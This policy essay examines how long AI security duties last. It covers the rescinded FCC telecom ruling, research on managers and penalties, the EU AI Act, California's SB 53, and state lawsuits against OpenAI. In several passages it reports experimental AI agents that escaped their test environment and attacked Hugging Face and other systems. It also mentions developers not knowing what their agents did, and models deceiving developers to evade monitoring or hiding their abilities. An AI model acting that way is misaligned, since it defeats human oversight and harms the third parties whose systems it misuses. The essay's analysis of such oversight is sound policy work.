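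In February, three trade associations asked the commission to withdraw the ruling. The commission withdrew it on November 20 by two votes to one, as USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025) records, and also dropped the companion proposal. The associations welcomed the decision and said they would keep working closely with the government on security.

The FCC's *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) gives the majority's legal reasons. The ruling extended to a company's whole network, but the 1994 Act covers only its switching premises. Courts have held that interception means capturing a message in transit, whereas measures such as stronger passwords also protect stored data. The commission can enforce the Act only through formal rules, and it had adopted the ruling without seeking public comment.

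These objections have some force, because the limit to switching premises is in the text of the Act. But they concern how the commission had acted, and it could have met several of them by consulting the public on narrower rules. Instead, it dropped the companion proposal before the public comment period began.

The majority also thought the ruling was bad policy. It applied the same broad duty to every telephone company, whatever its size, and didn't tell them which weaknesses to fix first. Small companies might have spent money on threats they didn't face. The FCC preferred to cooperate with the industry instead, and pointed out that companies had agreed to fix known flaws faster, review who had access to their systems, shut down unnecessary outbound connections and share more information about attacks.

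Much of the detail about these improvements comes from a letter the same three associations sent in October while asking for the ruling to be withdrawn. According to the letter, companies had taken the steps "where practical and commensurate with the risk", and some of the claims apply only to "some" companies. The order describes no audit that would show whether the companies did what they said.

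The improvements also do not show that cooperation works without compulsion, because the companies made them while the ruling was in force and its withdrawal was uncertain. The attack alone may have prompted them to act, but they may also have been complying with the ruling or trying to persuade the commission that it was unnecessary. Trying to persuade the commission would fit the model of Maxwell and colleagues, in which companies voluntarily do just enough to avoid a stricter law. The companies have not had that incentive since November 2025.

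Gomez (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*, objected to the withdrawal, arguing that the attack had shown how few incentives force companies to fix such weaknesses. The hackers' use of known flaws supports her argument, since these companies had strong commercial reasons to protect their networks and still had not made cheap repairs.

### What managers say about penalties

People who argue for legal requirements assume that penalties change what managers do. Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan tested this in *Motivating Management* (2005) by interviewing managers at 35 American companies, of which 17 were electroplaters (which coat metal parts) and 18 were chemical companies. They asked managers to describe and explain their most important environmental improvements before bringing up penalties, which made managers less likely to mention penalties merely because the interviewer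 had.

| | Electroplaters | Chemical companies with under 1,000 staff | Larger chemical companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies interviewed | 17 | 9 | 9 |
| Fines and prison | 90% thought the threat a powerful motive in their industry | 6 said penalties had affected their behaviour | 6 said penalties had no important effect |
| Closure | 60% saw a choice between complying and closing | 3 mentioned the possibility | 1 mentioned the possibility |
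| Typical reasons for improvements | Regulations and inspections | Regulations and large customers | Reputation and the trust of neighbours |

Few managers calculated the odds of a fine. Only 2 of the 17 electroplaters said that a penalty against another company had led them to take a particular step, and no chemical company said this unprompted. Managers often dismissed the penalized companies as "bad guys" unlike themselves, or knew too little about the case to learn from it.

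The smaller companies assumed that anyone who broke the law would eventually be caught and perhaps ruined. Gunningham and colleagues trace this belief to decades of steady enforcement. Regulators inspected every electroplater at least once a year, and most electroplaters came to take the regulations for granted. The researchers also cite a study of nursing homes that found almost no link between how well a home complied and how likely or severe its managers expected punishment to be.

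The fourth premise is that an outside requirement adds a cost to dropping a measure. These findings change how soon managers should be expected to drop one. If they weighed the expected penalty every year, they would drop an expensive control soon after enforcement weakened. If they comply out of habit, the control could survive for some time, even if the law has ended. But that habit took years of inspections to form, and the British device law and the telecom ruling had no comparable history.

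Most electroplaters believed that their industry's performance would decline without enforcement, but most said their own companies would keep running the treatment systems they had already installed. They might let minor tasks such as labelling hazardous materials lapse, and might never buy expensive new equipment. One said he would like to think his company would be prudent, but that before spending $80,000 or more it would check how others in the industry were behaving. This suggests that if an AI security law were repealed, companies would keep the controls they already had, but whether they upgraded them would depend on what their rivals did.

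The electroplater's remark also suggests that enforcement has a second function. Managers were willing to pay for safeguards only if their competitors paid too, so they wanted the law to catch those who cheated. Their main complaint about enforcement was that other companies escaped it. A penalty against a rival rarely made them do more, but it reassured them that they were not losing business by complying.

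Regulation sometimes led companies to adopt measures that saved them money, which gave them a reason to continue. One electroplater had to install a cooling tower, and its monthly water bill fell from $2,000–$3,000 to $126. A chemical company trying to avoid legal liability for its waste cut disposal costs from nearly $500,000 a year to less than $50,000. Most of the electroplaters had not looked for such savings until the law made them act. These measures no longer depend on the law, so if they survived a repeal, that would show the law had been useful, but not that it was still necessary.

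The leading AI developers are more like the large chemical companies than the electroplaters. The chemical companies could easily afford the fines, and several went well beyond what the law required. They feared that publicity about a violation could turn neighbours, customers and officials against them. A law affects companies like these partly because a lapse becomes a public offence if someone discovers it.

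The interviews have clear limits. Most of the managers said their companies complied with the law, and almost half said they complied because it was right, but people tend to describe their own motives flatteringly and may be reluctant to admit that they feared punishment. The interviewees were also responsible for environmental compliance and may have taken it more seriously than the executives who set their budgets. Gunningham and colleagues add that they cannot say whether regulation would matter much more to large companies in financial trouble, although that is when a voluntary measure is most likely to stop being profitable.

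### Rules that no longer fit

A rule can also last too long if the threat changes. The 1994 wiretap law has been in force for more than three decades, but Congress wrote it when the main concern was whether police could still listen to calls on new equipment. Its references to switching premises and interception made it a poor basis for defending whole networks against foreign hackers, so when the commission tried to stretch it to cover them, its interpretation was easy to challenge.

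Rules can instead become too broad. A manager at a large chemical company told Gunningham and colleagues that environmental regulation had been very important, but that some of it lacked scientific support and the money could have been better spent. The majority at the telecom regulator similarly complained about duties that ignored a company's size and risk. Companies have an interest in calling any costly rule outdated, so such claims need independent evidence.

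The EU has tried to avoid a gap like the one left when the American chemical rules expired. It intends to end overlapping requirements for radio equipment on December 11, 2027, the day the Cyber Resilience Act fully applies, so there will be no gap if the new rules start on time.

### When imposed rules outlast voluntary ones

| Rule | Legal basis | How long it applied | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
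| British device security | Act of Parliament | Since April 2024 | In force, with little sign of public enforcement |
| American chemical plant security | Temporary authority from Congress | Almost 16 years | Lapsed since July 2023 |
| American telecom ruling | Regulator's reading of a 1994 law | Ten months | Withdrawn in November 2025 |

Making these rules compulsory was not enough to make them last. The chemical programme lasted almost twice as long as Performance Track, a voluntary scheme that the Environmental Protection Agency ended after eight years. But Anthropic's general pledge to pause lasted 29 months, nearly three times as long as the telecom ruling, and Responsible Care has outlived both American security rules.

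A compulsory rule is more likely to last if it has no expiry date. The chemical programme needed a vote to renew it, and a single objection blocked renewal despite nearly unanimous support in the House and backing from the industry. The British device law stays in force unless its opponents win a vote to remove it.

How a government makes a rule also affects how long it lasts. A regulator that acts alone can reverse itself as soon as its majority changes. The telecom ruling was especially easy to reverse because the outgoing commission had skipped public consultation and relied on a strained reading of an old law. A slower process would have given companies more time to resist, but left the next commission fewer grounds for calling the rule unlawful.

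Someone has to check a practice regularly for it to last as long as the rule that requires it. Annual inspections had made compliance a habit for the electroplaters. The British device law has produced more policies, but the survey found that some companies published one and then answered few reports on time. Officials would learn more by reporting a harmless flaw each year and waiting for a reply than by checking a website for the right page.

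How long a measure lasts depends partly on its cost, even with good inspection. A disclosure policy costs little to maintain and treatment equipment is already paid for, so both could probably survive a period of weak enforcement. A law does the most to prolong measures that require new spending or slow down work every day, but only while companies believe it will remain in force and their rivals must obey it too.

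Finally, a practice is more likely to last when several authorities require it. Australia adopted rules like Britain's for devices made from March 2026, and the EU's will follow. A manufacturer that sells in all three markets would still need a disclosure policy if one of them repealed its law. American telephone companies' security practices are only partly protected in this way. State data protection laws and federal disclosure rules for listed companies still apply to them, but these mainly protect customers' data and investors, and a foreign intelligence service may have other targets.

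## What the law requires of AI developers' security, and how firmly

The European Union, California and New York have each passed laws that cover AI developers' security, and older laws on consumer protection and negligence also apply. These laws differ mainly in who decides how strong the security has to be. Some set a minimum that a company must meet whatever it has promised. Others require a company to write a security policy and follow it, but let the company decide how strong the security should be.

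| Law | Security duty | Who can change the level | Maximum fine | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Protect the riskiest models and their physical infrastructure adequately | EU legislators; the Commission judges what is adequate | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a policy that covers unreleased weights | The developer | $1 million per violation | State Attorney General |
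| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar to California's | The developer | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | State Attorney General |
| State consumer protection laws | Do not mislead the public about security | The developer, by changing what it promises | Varies; $10,000 per violation in Florida | Mainly state attorneys general |

### The European duty

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those that could cause harm on a large scale. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. They must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyber threats, as Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes in its summary of the rules. The Act requires "adequate" protection but doesn't list specific controls or a level on RAND's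 scale.

In July 2025 the EU published a code of practice, written by independent experts, that gives more detail. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed. Under its safety and security chapter, a developer states which attackers its defences should stop. These must include insiders and non-state outside attackers, roughly the group that SL3 covers. The developer then adopts the code's measures or others that achieve the same aims.

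A signatory therefore chooses only part of its standard. The minimum is still open to interpretation. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 standard in 2025 to exclude all sophisticated insiders, and a company and the Commission could easily disagree about how capable an insider the code covers.

Signing the code is one way to show compliance with the Act, but a developer that refuses to sign, or later withdraws, still has the same legal duty. No such law backed the White House commitments of 2023. Because the Act requires "adequate" protection, the standard can also rise as models become more dangerous, without an amendment. Protection that was adequate for a model in 2025 may be inadequate for one that can design weapons. However, a developer that can stop criminals but not a leading state's hackers can't know whether it complies until the Commission, or a court reviewing the Commission's decision,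 rules on the question.

### The first questions from Brussels

The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, get access to models, order a company to fix problems, and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents companies that provide these models. The law site Mondaq gives August 29 instead, which can't be right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on August 26 that the requests had gone out that week. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from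 EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported a Commission spokesman's confirmation the same afternoon. Mondaq's date may come from a LinkedIn post about the requests by Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, which Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) dates to the weekend of August 29.

Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access outside evaluators get and how companies monitor models after release. According to Euractiv, more than 30 companies received questions about copyright, but the Commission hasn't said how many had to answer the questions about security.

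Mätzler reports that the AI Office titled its letter "Simple request for information". Accounts differ on what happens if a company ignores such a request. According to Euractiv, the Commission would send a second request and fine the company only if it ignored that one too. According to Mondaq, a company can be fined for ignoring any request about a general-purpose model. The companies replied, so the difference has not mattered yet.

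In an October interview reported in dpa's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026), Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients. On November 6 the Commission sent both companies further questions, this time asking how many incidents their models had caused and which had happened in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that both had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies did not always know what their own agents had been doing. Companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed, which limits what the Commission can learn from their reports.

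She described a formal investigation as a possible next step, but the Commission has few staff to carry out many investigations. Before the new powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*), and those 40 have to assess the defences of companies with far larger security teams. The AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser and opened a channel for whistleblowers, and a panel of 60 scientists advises it.

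So far the Act has made developers describe their security to an authority that can punish a false answer, which no American pledge has done. It is unknown whether any developer has strengthened a security control as a result.

### Models that have not reached the market

The Act can be read either way on whether Article 55 applies to a model before its release. This matters because a developer's newest weights are often the ones most worth stealing, and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental versions of OpenAI's models.

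The EU AI Act imposes duties on companies that place general-purpose models on the European market, and it exempts research, testing and development before that point. On a narrow reading, a company that trains a model in California and never offers it in Europe would have no duties under the Act for that model.

The wide reading relies on Article 55, which requires developers to assess and reduce risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. A duty to address the risks of development would mean little if it began only after development ended. Arab 48 reports that Virkkunen also reads the rules as covering a model's life cycle.

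The two readings conflict most over models that a company keeps for its own use, and are easiest to reconcile for a model that the company later releases, because the Commission could then ask how the company had protected it from the start. OpenAI and Anthropic reported their incidents, but this does not show which reading is correct, since a company may report out of caution without accepting that it had to.

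In practice, a developer that stores all its weights on the same systems can't easily protect only the released ones. But separate clusters for the most sensitive models, like those Anthropic has set up, would make that easier. If the narrow reading prevailed, protection under EU law would be least certain for these sensitive models.

### California's rule about companies' own rules

California's law avoids this problem because it covers unreleased weights. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenues above $500 million. Each must publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects, including how it prevents insiders and outsiders from altering or copying unreleased weights without permission.

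The developer must then follow its framework. If it doesn't, or if it misleads the public about its compliance, it risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, so an Attorney General with other priorities could leave the law unenforced without anyone repealing it.

SB 53 sets no minimum level of security. Suppose one developer promises in its framework to defend against state hackers, while another promises passwords and an annual review. Both comply if they do what they wrote, but the first developer has many more ways to break the law, so a cautious lawyer would advise it to promise less.

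SB 53 does little to bring thefts of model weights to light. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, but unauthorised access to weights and loss of control over a model count only if they result in death or injury. A developer that found a foreign intelligence service had copied its best model would probably not have to report the theft under this law until somebody got hurt. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. It is therefore doubtful whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack.

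The provisions protecting employees may be more useful. Staff who manage these risks can tell the Attorney General that their company has violated the law, and the company may not forbid this or retaliate. For example, an engineer could report that two-party authorisation had lapsed if the company's framework had promised it.

A developer may redact parts of its published framework to protect its security or trade secrets, but it must explain what kind of material it removed and keep the full text for five years. An investigator could later compare the full text with what the company did. These rules partly answer the objection that openness about security helps attackers.

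### How a developer may lower its own standard

Under SB 53, a developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. No official has to approve the change, and the law doesn't specify what counts as a good enough reason.

A company's framework might require a second person's approval before any employee can access the model weights. If the company stops requiring that approval while the framework still promises it, it breaks the law. But if it first rewrites the framework to promise only "appropriate access controls", it can probably drop the approval immediately and explain the change within a month. The company drops the same safeguard in both cases, but only the first could lead to a penalty.

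A company that rewrites its framework still takes some risks. Critics can cite the date and text of its published justification, and the company risks a penalty for misleading the public if it misrepresents its reasons. For example, it can't safely claim that the danger has passed if its own staff have reported the opposite. If someone later sues over a theft, the old version would also be useful evidence that the company knew of a stronger measure and once thought it worth having.

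These requirements make it harder for a developer to weaken its security commitments quietly, but the consequences of doing so openly depend on whether anyone reacts. Companies that missed their climate targets seldom faced a reaction. A developer can also avoid most of the consequences by publishing a framework vague enough that it will never need to rewrite it.

### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary, while its separate Frontier Compliance Framework serves as its framework under California's SB 53. The pledge to pause that Anthropic dropped in February 2026 was in the voluntary policy, so the state's penalty for breaking a framework probably would not have applied even if Anthropic had left the pledge in place and then broken it.

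The advocate Nathan Calvin objected that Anthropic's compliance document was the weaker of the two, but the company has a reasonable case for keeping them separate. If its most ambitious policy were also its legal framework, admitting a lapse as small as its late tests in 2024 could expose it to a penalty, which would give it a strong reason to promise only what it was sure it could deliver. Separate documents let it try out a demanding promise before making it legally binding.

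The drawback is that its most demanding promises have the least legal support, and readers may not realise which document they are reading. Every developer has the same incentive, so laws of this kind may lead developers to keep their best commitments out of the documents the laws cover.

SB 53 still applies in part to voluntary policies, because it forbids a developer to make materially false or misleading statements in any document about how it manages catastrophic risk. Anthropic couldn't, for example, claim in its voluntary policy to have an insider threat programme if it had none. But a promise about the future isn't false just because the company later changes its mind, and the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

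### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Within weeks, The Midas Project, the watchdog group that had earlier criticised xAI's late framework, accused OpenAI of breaking its own Preparedness Framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk, the first of its models to get that rating. According to The Midas Project, the framework required models with that rating to have safeguards against deceiving people, sabotaging research or hiding their abilities, and OpenAI had released this one without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a high-risk model could also work independently for long periods, and that its tests and experts had found that this model could not.

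Both sides' positions have weaknesses. OpenAI conceded that the wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test of this kind of independence, though it had explained its interpretation in the safety report published with the model. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release, and pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global rankings for completing tasks alone. Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found them unambiguous.

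The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no public ruling or penalty is known to have followed, but this does not show that OpenAI complied. The dispute reveals a weakness in this kind of law. The company wrote the rule, ran the tests that decided whether it applied, and interpreted it when challenged. A court could reject a strained interpretation, but ambiguous wording would give the company a good defence.

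Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, called violating SB 53 especially embarrassing because the law requires only "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and honesty about it. If he is right about the facts, a company could violate even these requirements and face no visible consequences for most of a year.

### Audits and the other state laws

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's approach. Large developers must publish a framework, follow it, and report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A developer would therefore still need a published framework if California repealed SB 53.

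Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits, and California passed its own auditing laws in 2026. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, also ordered research into a "kill switch" for AI agents that escape control.

One weakness of SB 53 is that nobody outside the company regularly checks whether it follows its framework. Audits address this, but they don't raise a low standard if the auditors, like Responsible Care's, only check the company against goals it chose itself.

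### How a promise gains legal force

A voluntary promise can have legal consequences even where no AI statute mentions it, because consumer protection laws forbid businesses to deceive the public. If a company advertises that it tests dangerous models in isolation but doesn't, the authorities can sue over the false statement. In 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a national law of this kind, was among the authorities investigating AI developers.

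California has relied on this route. Its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and subpoenaed documents from OpenAI later that month. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) presents the subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into the company's security incidents. Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the suit as the first by a state over the AI cyberattacks.

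The suit makes two main claims. The first is that OpenAI deceived the public about its security. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, OpenAI had given assurances of strict controls and constant oversight during experimental tests, while its agents escaped and misused other organisations' systems. The second is that OpenAI's conduct was a public nuisance, an old legal category for activities that endanger the community. This claim doesn't depend on any promise. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta's office as calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test dangerous models in a flawed environment.

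Bonta alleges at least 80 incidents and accuses OpenAI of obstructing his inquiries by handing over little beyond blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has published detailed reports, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. It also objects that California has singled it out for a problem every major developer has found. No court has yet tested the allegations.

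Reuters and Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes the lawsuit as a consumer protection and nuisance case and does not mention SB 53. The older laws in those areas would allow a stronger remedy than SB 53, which provides only limited penalties in cases like this. Bonta wants a court to order safer testing and to make OpenAI give up profits from the practices he objects to.

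Florida had sued OpenAI before the attack became public. According to *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, from the Florida Attorney General's Office, the suit accuses the company of concealing the dangers of ChatGPT, including to children, which is a separate issue from the security of its models. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports that Florida has since asked, in the same suit, for a temporary order to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models without outside oversight. If a judge granted the order, OpenAI would need outside oversight to continue that work, which no AI statute in the United States yet requires.

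The law on deception has the same gap as SB 53, because a developer that openly withdraws a commitment no longer deceives anyone by failing to keep it. A developer that never says anything specific about its security has even less legal risk, so a successful suit could lead the whole industry to disclose less.

In a negligence case, dropping a safeguard that has become common practice can count against a company. The victim has to prove that the company owed a duty of care, fell short of it and thereby caused the harm. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists negligence among Florida's ten claims.

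OpenAI's point about other developers could help it here, because a weak test environment may look like normal practice if every major developer has let agents escape. But American courts don't always accept an industry's habits as a defence. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owner responsible because radios were a cheap, sensible precaution and a whole industry may be slow to adopt one. By that reasoning, a developer could be negligent for lacking a safeguard even if none of its rivals had it.

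For stolen weights, negligence is still a weak deterrent, because victims might never trace their losses to the theft.

When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it signed a binding agreement with California that included security commitments and an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report. Such a promise to a public authority can be firmer than a company's own framework, because OpenAI can't rewrite the agreement as it can its framework. California had this leverage because OpenAI needed the state's approval to restructure. It has no similar hold over a developer that was an ordinary company from the start.

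### Penalties beside the cost of security

Developers rarely publish what they spend on protecting their weights, so the invented control that cost $60 million a year can serve as a yardstick. Suppose a developer with annual turnover of $30 billion goes without that control for a year, in breach of the law. Ignoring exchange rates, the expected penalty is the maximum multiplied by the chance that the authorities find out:

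| Law | Maximum penalty | Expected at 30% detection | Expected at 5% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1M | $0.3M | $0.05M |
| SB 53, if every day is a violation | $365M | $110M | $18M |
| EU AI Act, 3% of turnover | $900M | $270M | $45M |

A single penalty under California's SB 53 would be less than the cost of running the control for a week, even if detection were certain. The figure in the second row depends on how a court counts violations, which SB 53 does not explain. Nolan reports that penalties could run into millions of dollars, depending on the breach's severity and duration. That is far below the total if each day counted as a separate violation.

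For any developer with turnover above €500 million, 3% of turnover exceeds €15 million, so the European penalty grows with the company, unlike a fixed fine. In the example, the expected fine exceeds the cost of the control if the chance of detection is above 6.7% (60 ÷ 900).

But these fines are maximums. According to Mondaq, the Commission has to show that a breach was intentional or negligent, and the fine depends on the breach's seriousness and duration. If the Commission imposed a tenth of the maximum, the expected fine with a 30% chance of detection would be $27 million, less than half the cost of the control. A company that benefits from the control itself would need less incentive from the law, but a rule with a vague standard and few inspectors may not provide even that.

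The table also covers only the case where the company breaks the law. In California it can legally save the $60 million, without penalty, by changing its framework. In Europe it would still have to convince the Commission that its security was adequate without the control.

Consumer protection suits could cost developers more than penalties under either AI law. Florida's penalty is $10,000 per violation, so a court that counted 100,000 misled customers separately could impose $1 billion. It might instead count one misleading statement as one violation, and companies can't estimate this risk well until courts decide such cases. A court order to stop unsafe testing might worry a developer more than a fine.

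### Federal orders and the fight over state laws

In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies training the largest models to tell the federal government how they protected the model weights, both physically and against hackers. The order initially covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold SB 53 later adopted. It did not require any particular level of protection. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, which he could do without a vote in Congress. The duty had lasted less than 15 months, so companies had little time to get used to complying.

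SB 53 is harder to remove. It has no expiry date, and its opponents need either a vote in California or a federal law that preempts, or overrides, it. Under its own terms, SB 53 will not apply where federal law preempts it.

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. States with "onerous" AI laws would also lose access to some federal broadband money. The order doesn't repeal any state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that a president has no power to repeal one. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement that federal regulation already overrides some state AI laws, which EPIC also disputes.

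This kind of pressure can weaken a law before any judge rules on it. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a law that mainly requires notice. According to EPIC, the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may not have been the main reason, since companies could also lobby the state. Colorado's law did not deal with model weights, but it was clearly weakened, and California's legislature could face the same choice.

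Congress has been reluctant to override the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The leading proposal since then is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. Its original text would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That might have included SB 53, which protects model weights through a transparency duty, although the word "new" could have exempted existing laws.

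Trahan announced a different approach in November, after the Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that her new version would override only weaker state laws and that Obernolte had not yet agreed to it. Trahan had not published the full text by the end of the month, and Trump could still veto a bill that left the stronger state laws in place.

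The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law at the start of December 2026. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a panel that week at which the head of a technology trade group argued that conflicting state rules are costly, especially for small companies, and asked for a single national standard. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to a clause in the FRONTIER Act that would restrict the states for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI".

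A single standard would be easier to follow, and it could require more than SB 53 does, such as a minimum level of protection for weights. But it would make the duty depend on one enforcer. If Congress overrode the state laws and federal officials then lost interest, a developer could let its security lapse and California would have no power to intervene. Under Trahan's version, the state could still enforce its own law wherever it was stricter.
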